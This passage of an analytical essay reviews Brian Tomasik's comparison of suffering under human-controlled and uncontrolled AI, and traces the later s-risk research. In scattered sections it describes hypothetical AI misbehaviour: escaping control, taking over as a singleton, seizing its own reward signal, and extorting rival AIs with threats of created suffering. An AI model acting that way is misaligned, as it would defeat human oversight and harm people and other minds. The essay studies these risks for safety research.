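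Tomasik later developed this idea with two examples. In the first, the sign flip, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values, V, and is instructed to maximize it. A cosmic ray hits the computer and changes V to −V. The AI then fills the galaxies with whatever humans consider most evil, and the more accurately its makers described their values, the worse the result. Tomasik calls this a toy example. Error-correcting memory would deal with cosmic rays, and several teams could check each other's work for sign errors made by people.

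People make mistakes of this kind. In 2016, hackers sent a fake Google warning to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and one of them replied that the email was "legitimate", having meant to type "illegitimate". This two-letter error was much more dangerous than pure gibberish would have been, and the hackers got into the account.

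The other example, misconfigured minds, is closer to the one in the essay. People ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong. Tomasik finds this a little more realistic than the sign flip and far less dreadful, because the suffering is a side effect rather than the goal.

These examples imply that the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as more work goes into alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend. The risk is about zero with no such work, because AI then ends up with goals unrelated to human values, and it is zero again with perfect alignment. Nobody knows whether the world is still short of the peak, where more alignment work increases the risk, or past it, where more work reduces the risk.

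Tomasik also gives a calculation that suggests it could be dangerous to teach an AI to oppose suffering. Let M be the most suffering that an AI could create, and suppose that the future would contain only a millionth of that by default. An AI that opposed suffering could then prevent at most M/1,000,000. If a sign flip with probability p would produce the full M, the expected harm is greater than the benefit when

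p × M > M/1,000,000

so a probability of anything over one in a million would be too high. People who want more of something rare, such as paperclips, have less to fear from a sign flip, because there is little for the AI to take away.

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and it does ignore the harm an AI could do even if nobody taught it to oppose suffering. Almost every human value system opposes suffering to some degree, so flipping the sign of ordinary human values would also be a catastrophe. Tomasik points out that classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, has the same worst case as negative utilitarianism. The extra risk from suffering-focused values is therefore much smaller than the calculation suggests, unless the AI would otherwise have had goals like a paperclip maximizer's. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does more good than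 harm, at least among people who can study such problems, but he is less sure about building that concern into an AI.

It isn't clear that near misses are the worst outcomes overall, because the curve leaves out every other source of suffering. An AI that made misconfigured minds might still avoid simulating experiences that humans abhor, such as torture and being eaten alive. A paperclip maximizer would simulate them if doing so were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience so badly that they would create much less of it than a well-aligned AI would. But something like a sign flip could be so terrible that even a tiny probability of it would outweigh these points. Tomasik says he has no firm opinion.

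### Several AIs at once

The score table has no column for a multipolar outcome. This is a big gap, since a soft takeoff could lead to such an outcome, at least for a time.

On this topic, Tomasik mostly discusses conflict. He thinks a singleton, controlled or not, would reduce the risk of conflicts that cause damage on a cosmic scale. He counts this in favor of a fast takeoff, which makes a singleton more likely. But people could bring about a singleton in very different ways. Cooperation among AI developers would give more people a say and improve the odds of human control. Speeding up the leading project might reduce those odds and make an arms race worse.

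The AI researcher Marcus Hutter imagines a society of AIs that compete for computing power as animals compete for food, and suggests that this competition might make their starting conditions irrelevant. If so, it would hardly matter whose values the first AIs had. Tomasik thinks the starting point could still matter a great deal, since evolution often depended on particular events such as asteroid impacts.

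A multipolar column would be hard to fill in, even with made-up numbers. Conflict would get a large negative score. Bargaining might get a positive one, because a group that cared about suffering could trade something else for more humane treatment of digital minds. But competition could push every group to use the cheapest digital workers available, even if they suffered.

Tomasik is more confident about brain emulations. He thinks an arms race among them, or a careless transition to them, would probably cause more suffering than a slower path on which altruists had more influence, even if those altruists didn't prioritize suffering. Emulations are much more predictable than other AI, he argues, because they would have human-like goals, including both maximizing and minimizing ones, and would usually want to colonize space. This mostly removes two of the main hopes for uncontrolled AI, that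 it might be a pure minimizer or might not colonize space. Emulations might also be harder to wipe out, since germs couldn't infect them and they could run on other energy sources during a nuclear winter, though computer viruses might be a serious threat.

This argument is stronger than the general comparison because both sides involve human-like minds. Both would probably run simulations for their own sake, so the largest score in the human column doesn't distinguish them. The main remaining difference is the influence of careful and compassionate people, and it's easier to believe that this helps.

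Emulations would also affect who controls later AI. Bostrom argues that starting with them means two risky transitions, from humans to emulations and from emulations to AI. Tomasik answers that AI will arrive in stages, and that an early stage would pose little threat to emulations that matched its speed and intelligence, but a large one to biological humans. He also expects emulations to work as hard as anyone at controlling the AI they build. This matters less if emulations come late. Tomasik now puts the chance that they will precede AI built from scratch at 30%, down from 42% in the table that Stafforini copied, because neurons turned out to be more complicated than he had assumed.

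### Counting happiness

People who value happiness need to add another row to the score table. Suppose that human control would produce H more units of happiness than an uncontrolled AI would, and that each unit makes up for w units of suffering. On Tomasik's scores, human control is then the better outcome when

w × H > 18.2

This condition is easy to meet for anyone who thinks happiness and suffering are equally important, since people would try to create happiness and a paperclip maximizer wouldn't. But on Tomasik's threshold view, w is 0 for extreme suffering, so H makes no difference.

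Stafforini gives only a 5% probability that human control of AI would mean less expected suffering, a figure he kept in *My beliefs, updated* in November 2020. He thinks an uncontrolled AI would probably cause no suffering, because he doubts that its helpers would be sentient, whereas human control would lead to some suffering and much more happiness. He is therefore more pessimistic than Tomasik about whether human control reduces suffering, but he still has a strong reason to want it, because he holds that happiness is as good as suffering of the same intensity is bad.

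One thought experiment against Tomasik's values describes a wonderful life interrupted every 10,000 years by a tenth of a second of torture. Most people would surely accept such a life, but they would be accepting the torture in return for their own happiness. In most of the futures Tomasik worries about, simulated animals or digital workers suffer and get nothing in return, and it is less obvious that other people's happiness can justify that.

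Optimists also argue that very good futures are more likely than very bad ones because people will aim for the good ones. This is a fair reason to expect little suffering from sadists. It is a weaker objection to the estimate of −100 for valued simulations, where most of the suffering would be incidental. Factory farming is a discouraging precedent because it was meant to produce cheap food but has caused enormous suffering.

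The table also leaves out the killing of everyone on Earth. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) discusses the main views on whether that would be bad. On equivalence views, the badness of extinction depends entirely on how it happens, so the violent deaths of billions would be terrible whatever came afterwards. Further-loss views also count the loss of the future that those people and their descendants would have had. A few years of death and terror on one planet would count for very little in Tomasik's units, but many people would regard mass killing as a decisive objection to uncontrolled AI.

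### Whether alignment reduces suffering

Some researchers who prioritize suffering still think that alignment helps. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that superintelligent AI could either cause such suffering or help to avoid it, and that some AI safety work also reduces the risk. One reason is that people still in control can correct their mistakes. Another is that most humans have some compassion and can change their minds, so those who care about digital minds could try to persuade them, whereas an uncontrolled AI might have no reason to listen.

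The main difficulty for this position is the near-miss argument, which counts against alignment that almost works, though not against alignment that works. Researchers can't choose in advance which of these they will produce. The benefits also depend on who is in control, since successful alignment would help a cruel government as much as a kind one. Tomasik gives a 53% probability that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI-safety organization, reduces suffering in the far future, so he seems to find these considerations almost evenly balanced.

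The same disagreement arises in the debate over pausing AI development. Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, cites Tomasik's 52% and says supporters of a pause often assume that a human-controlled future would obviously be better. He thinks it is unclear whether human control makes the worst outcomes more or less likely. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* recommends checking policy proposals for their effects on suffering, on the grounds that suffering is important under virtually every plausible moral theory.

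One reply to Vinding is that superintelligent AI could cause suffering on a much larger scale than humans could, so preventing it should come first. This is a good argument for delaying superintelligence, but not for human control over it, since people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same power. However, a delay might make a multipolar outcome more likely, because more groups would have time to build advanced AI of their own.

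## Its recommendations and its influence on research into suffering risks

Tomasik can't say with confidence whether human control of AI would reduce suffering, so he recommends studying that question before pushing hard for or against such control. He also gives each of eight kinds of project a score out of ten, which is his rough, subjective guess at how useful it would be to people who want to reduce suffering.

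| Project | Score | Main drawback he sees |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI causes more suffering | 10 | None |
| Promote AI safety work aimed at avoiding suffering | 10 | People with other priorities may object |
| Work on controlling AI and giving it the intended values | 4 | It might increase suffering, and others will eventually fund it |
| Study how an AI takeoff would unfold, and steer it | 3 | Others will study it, and technology is hard to redirect |
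| Promote cooperation on the values given to AI | 2 | It is very hard to achieve |
| Make the arrival of brain emulation smoother and safer | 2 | AI built from scratch may well come first |
| Influence the moral values of those likely to control AI | 2 | It is less cooperative than the alternatives |
| Promote a singleton | 1 | It could worsen an arms race |

A simple calculation shows why the research question might deserve a 10. Suppose, for illustration, that work on AI control does one unit of good if human control reduces suffering and one unit of harm if it increases suffering. At Tomasik's 52%, the expected value of the work is

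0.52 × 1 − 0.48 × 1 = 0.04

If people knew the answer first, they could do the work only if it helped, which would be worth

0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0 = 0.52

or 13 times as much. But this assumes that the research produces an answer. Tomasik allowed 5 to 10 years for it, followed by 5 to 10 years of building contacts with AI developers and 10 to 20 years of lobbying for safety funding. His figure of 52% suggests that the question is still open, so "none" seems too generous. The research could take up many years without changing anyone's decision.

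Tomasik rated AI control only a 4, although he thought controlled AI "seems more likely good than bad". He expected the field to attract massive investment because everyone has a reason to care about it. He also expected it to need thousands of researchers and hundreds of thousands of programmers. A few altruists could therefore do more by working on questions that nobody else was asking. He planned to work mainly on those questions and give money to AI safety when good opportunities arose.

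This division of labor made more sense given how late he expected AI to arrive. He acknowledged that early safety work is most valuable if AI arrives sooner and more suddenly than people expect. Because he expected a soft takeoff, he also thought it was probably naive to try to influence a company such as DeepMind in the hope of shaping the AI that would take over the world. Now that private companies lead the field and many forecasters expect human-level AI much sooner, safety work at those companies deserves a higher score by his own reasoning.

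Tomasik gives emulation safety a 2, even though he is more confident that it would reduce suffering. He thinks it might need more politics than technical research, because uploading people with good values could be enough. He also gives cooperation on values a 2. His example is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Tomasik likes it as an ideal but expects groups to push their own agendas. He also worries that promoting it would lead people to think it was likely, and so to see human control as safer than it is.

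### Designing AI to fail safely

A fail-safe design is meant to limit the suffering an AI causes if people lose control of it. Tomasik suggests several:

- Stop the AI from colonizing space, or make it do so in less harmful ways.
- Give it a goal of minimizing something, so that it has less reason to create new universes.
- Give it a simple goal, which might require fewer suffering subroutines.
- Give it an expensive goal, so that it has fewer resources left for running complex minds.

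The last suggestion depends on what an AI gives up by doing research. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible loses paperclips whenever it devotes a planet to research, whereas one whose goal is a single paperclip on each planet can achieve this with few resources and use nearly everything else to check for mistakes, perhaps by running enormous numbers of simulations. On the other hand, the maximizer might try to create new universes, and the AI with the modest goal would be easier to bargain with. Tomasik also imagines telling an AI to be 70% sure that it has made one paperclip and then abandon its plans for space. That might cause little suffering, depending on how thoroughly the AI checked.

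Tomasik argues that preventing colonization seems about as hard as controlling an AI, since people who could reliably keep an AI from spreading into space should already be able to control it. He raises this objection only against the first design, but a version of it applies to the others. A simple goal helps only if the AI ends up with that goal, and an AI that escapes control may have acquired a completely different one.

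Tomasik's colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute made the fullest case for fail-safe design. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argues that avoiding the worst outcomes, those with vast suffering, may be much easier than achieving a utopia, because a utopia requires the right people to build the AI, know which values to give it, find a way to do so, and protect it from many unexpected failures.

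One of Gloor's proposals is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. Developers who already worry about near misses might agree to this. For less careful projects, he suggests a "dummy goal" that is easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure progress with. If the system unexpectedly became superintelligent, it would at least be pursuing something fairly harmless.

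Gloor would also concentrate safety work on the kinds of AI whose failures would be worst. A pure reinforcement learner might seize control of its own reward signal (wireheading). Keeping the signal at its maximum would take few resources, so the AI could spend most of them on defense and research, much like the AI that wants one paperclip per planet. Reinforcement learning is now only one part of how developers train leading models, so it's unclear how far this worry applies to them.

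Choosing a backup goal is difficult. Sotala and Gloor point out that if an AI's backup goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to coerce it. They also discuss Yudkowsky's proposal to keep AI designs far from those that would produce the worst outcomes. If an AI never contains a complete description of human values, reversing its goal can't make it pursue whatever humans consider most evil. However, such an AI couldn't simply be told to create the best possible future.

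Some fail-safe designs would also be controversial. Tomasik guesses that if an AI killed humanity, most AI scientists would want it to at least spread life and build intricate things in space. They might accept a safeguard against torture but reject one that left the universe empty.

### Why Tomasik favors compromise

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik rejects the idea that people who prioritize suffering should try to stop space colonization, even if it would probably increase suffering. Tomasik at first resisted the argument for cooperation, which he credits the researcher Carl Shulman with encouraging.

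Tomasik expects that the people who keep developing advanced technology will eventually hold most of the world's power, and that they will tend to be the ones who most want to colonize space. He thinks opposing them would have only a tiny chance of success, so he would rather offer them a deal in which suffering reducers accept colonization and the colonists take more care to prevent suffering. If, for example, opposition had a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering at stake and a deal had a 30% chance of preventing a fifth of it, the deal would prevent six times as much suffering in expectation.

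The other side might not have to give up much. Gloor considers a cooperative AI whose goal is to fill space with happy simulations. It could use algorithms that are less likely to suffer and run fewer detailed simulations of the past. He suggests this might prevent most of the incidental suffering while giving up no more than about 15% of the happy simulations.

Tomasik also compares the situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate over many rounds. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the best strategies were never the first to defect. Tomasik therefore advises suffering reducers not to defect first but to be ready to retaliate for a while if the other side ignores their concerns.

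The comparison with Axelrod's game is weak because cooperation there depends on players being able to punish cheating in later rounds. Tomasik expects a singleton to gain lasting control eventually, and suffering reducers would then have no way to punish a broken promise. A deal would have to shape the AI's values before the singleton takes control, and a small group of altruists may have little to bargain with.

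His argument about reputation doesn't have this problem. Most people already want to prevent suffering, and Tomasik fears that a confrontational movement would make them hostile to the cause, as the Unabomber's violence damaged the reputation of people who criticize technology. Cooperation is also safer if he is wrong. He thinks there is about a 30% chance that technological development would prevent more suffering than it causes even without a deal, in which case stopping it would be a terrible mistake.

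He gave similar advice about AI developers, whom he called "the allies we need most at this stage". He opposed lobbying for restrictions on their research, at least in the short term. He also warned against alarming the military, since an arms race might multiply funding for unsafe AI by 10 or even 100. But he assumed that no project would produce anything dangerous for a decade or two, and he thought developers might later want governments to restrict them. His case for cooperation therefore doesn't rule out regulation now.

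### Whether the essay founded the field

Research on suffering risks began before Tomasik's AI essay. In 2011 he posted "A few dystopic future scenarios" on Felicifia, a forum about utilitarianism. The post covered many of the same dangers, including simulations full of suffering. He first wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* that December. The Foundational Research Institute dates from 2013, a year before the AI essay.

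Others were developing related ideas. In 2013 Bostrom wrote about "flawed realization", which Sotala and Gloor use to mean much the same thing as a near miss. He also coined the term "mind crime" for the harm an AI might do by creating and mistreating conscious simulations, and discussed it in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Tomasik's own essay on near misses, on his website Reducing Suffering, refers readers to a 2014 explanation by David Althaus. A LessWrong post, *The AI design space near the FAI*, also argues that an almost-friendly AI could be more dangerous than one whose makers never tried to make it friendly. Its example is a near miss that would not cause much suffering, in which an AI that loves humanity decides to put it out of its misery and releases a virus that makes people blissful until they die.

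Althaus and Gloor seem to have introduced the term "s-risk" later, in September 2016, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They write that Tomasik "essentially coined the term", but the work they cite is his *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, which supplied most of the longer phrase that they shortened to "s-risk".

The definition has changed since then. Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* quotes an early version, which compared the amount of suffering with Earth's past suffering. In the 2019 version, the amount of suffering has to be significant compared with the future suffering that people could influence. If the future is likely to contain trillions of times as much suffering as Earth's past, an event that merely exceeded Earth's past suffering would no longer count.

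Althaus and Gloor also distinguish s-risks from existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. They imagine an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones. That would be an s-risk because the suffering is enormous, but not an existential risk, because happy beings would still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one. In his 2017 talk *S-risks*, Max Daniel instead presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, though he granted that some might fall outside it.

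The clearest trace of the AI essay is in Gloor's 2016 paper, which links to Tomasik's comparison of controlled and uncontrolled AI. Gloor divides bad outcomes into three types:

- **Controlled AI gone bad.** The AI does what its makers want, but they want to punish their enemies, don't care about nonhuman minds, or let every person do as they please with a planet or galaxy.
- **Near misses.** The makers try to give the AI good values but make a mistake.
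- **Uncontrolled AI.** The suffering comes from the AI's workers, its simulations or its wars with other AIs.

Tomasik discusses all three, but Gloor makes it easier to match each with a remedy, such as better values for the first and backup goals for the second. The influence may have gone both ways, since Tomasik kept revising his essay until about 2017 and could have written some of his remarks on fail-safe design after Gloor's paper.

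Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper draws less on the essay. It covers three ways superintelligence could cause s-risks: suffering subroutines, which it credits to Tomasik, and mind crime and flawed realization, which it credits to Bostrom. Tomasik had named suffering subroutines in 2011, so even this credit doesn't depend on the AI essay. His contribution in the essay was to ask which AI outcome would cause more suffering and to attempt a comparison, rather than to found the field.

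### From side effects to conflict

Most of the suffering in Tomasik's comparison is a side effect of an AI or its owners pursuing other goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk later gave more attention to suffering that an AI might cause on purpose. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni calls the first kind incidental and the second agential, and adds natural s-risks, which occur without anyone's involvement.

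An AI that isn't sadistic could still cause suffering deliberately, as a way to extort another AI. If one AI cares about suffering and its rival doesn't, the rival can threaten to create suffering minds unless it gets its way. The threat is more effective the more the first AI cares. Althaus and Gloor briefly mentioned this danger in 2016, and in 2017 Sotala and Gloor recommended research on extortion in economics, game theory and decision theory.

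Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the Center, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), made conflict a central topic. Clifton asks why advanced AI systems might fail to reach agreements that would leave all of them better off. For instance, they might misjudge each other's strength or be unable to make promises that the others believe. Tomasik, by contrast, mentions conflict mainly as a reason to prefer a singleton, and promoting one is his lowest-scoring project. Research on avoiding conflict doesn't require anyone to decide whether human control is better, since threats could be disastrous with or without it.

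Work on the values given to AI has also continued. In July 2026, Leighton and Veldran argued in *The moral blind spot in AI governance* that AI governance has largely overlooked intense suffering on a large scale. They warn about misused AI, misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI whose values are aligned with ours but don't put preventing suffering first. The last doesn't fit neatly into either of Tomasik's columns, because nobody would be steering the AI but its goals would be human. It might therefore make the moral failings of the present permanent.

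Leighton and Veldran's complaint is much like the one Althaus and Gloor made ten years earlier, which suggests that s-risk research has had little effect on AI governance. It has had some success elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* brought the 2017 paper to a podcast audience, and according to the EA Forum's *S-risks*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours rates the topic a "potential highest priority area". But the field is still small, and LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* lists only two effective altruism organizations that focus mainly on s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering.

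### Whether the work is too speculative

A common objection to s-risk research is that its scenarios are too speculative to act on. Althaus and Gloor reply that only one of them has to come true. If there were ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The arithmetic is right, but the scenarios aren't independent. Many of them require that computers can suffer and that AI will spread through space. If computers can't suffer, all the scenarios about suffering digital minds are impossible. The reply therefore works better against someone who doubts the details of each scenario than against someone who doubts an assumption the scenarios share.

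Shulman has argued that futures with more suffering than happiness are unlikely. An advanced civilization might use some of its resources to produce as much pleasure or suffering as possible per unit of energy. The results could outweigh all other pleasure and suffering, so even a slight preference for pleasure would make the total positive. Sotala and Gloor answer that the same technology would make threats worse, and that a future can contain astronomical suffering even if happiness outweighs it. This is a good reply for people who think happiness can't make up for torture, but those who think it can should still find Shulman's argument reassuring.

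Althaus and Gloor say that some prominent effective altruists privately estimated that future happiness would outweigh suffering by a million to one. They consider this overconfident, because nobody understands the far future well enough to justify such an extreme ratio. That seems right, but their criticism doesn't establish how much suffering to expect.

Even if the risks are real, it may be impossible to do much about them. Althaus and Gloor argue that avoiding the worst futures should be easier than creating a wonderful one, which they compare to hitting a bull's-eye. This assumes that people can tell which actions make the worst futures less likely. Tomasik describes a Buddhist practice of releasing captive animals out of compassion, which became a business in which people order birds to set free and hunters wait nearby to catch them again. Efforts to prevent suffering centuries from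 now could go wrong in less visible ways, and nobody could correct them by watching the results.

In late 2015, when Tomasik came to expect even slower progress in AI, he had doubts of his own about working on AGI so early. He still thought some of the work was worth doing, because research on decision theory would be useful whenever AI arrived and an early start would help ensure that people took safety seriously once the field matured.
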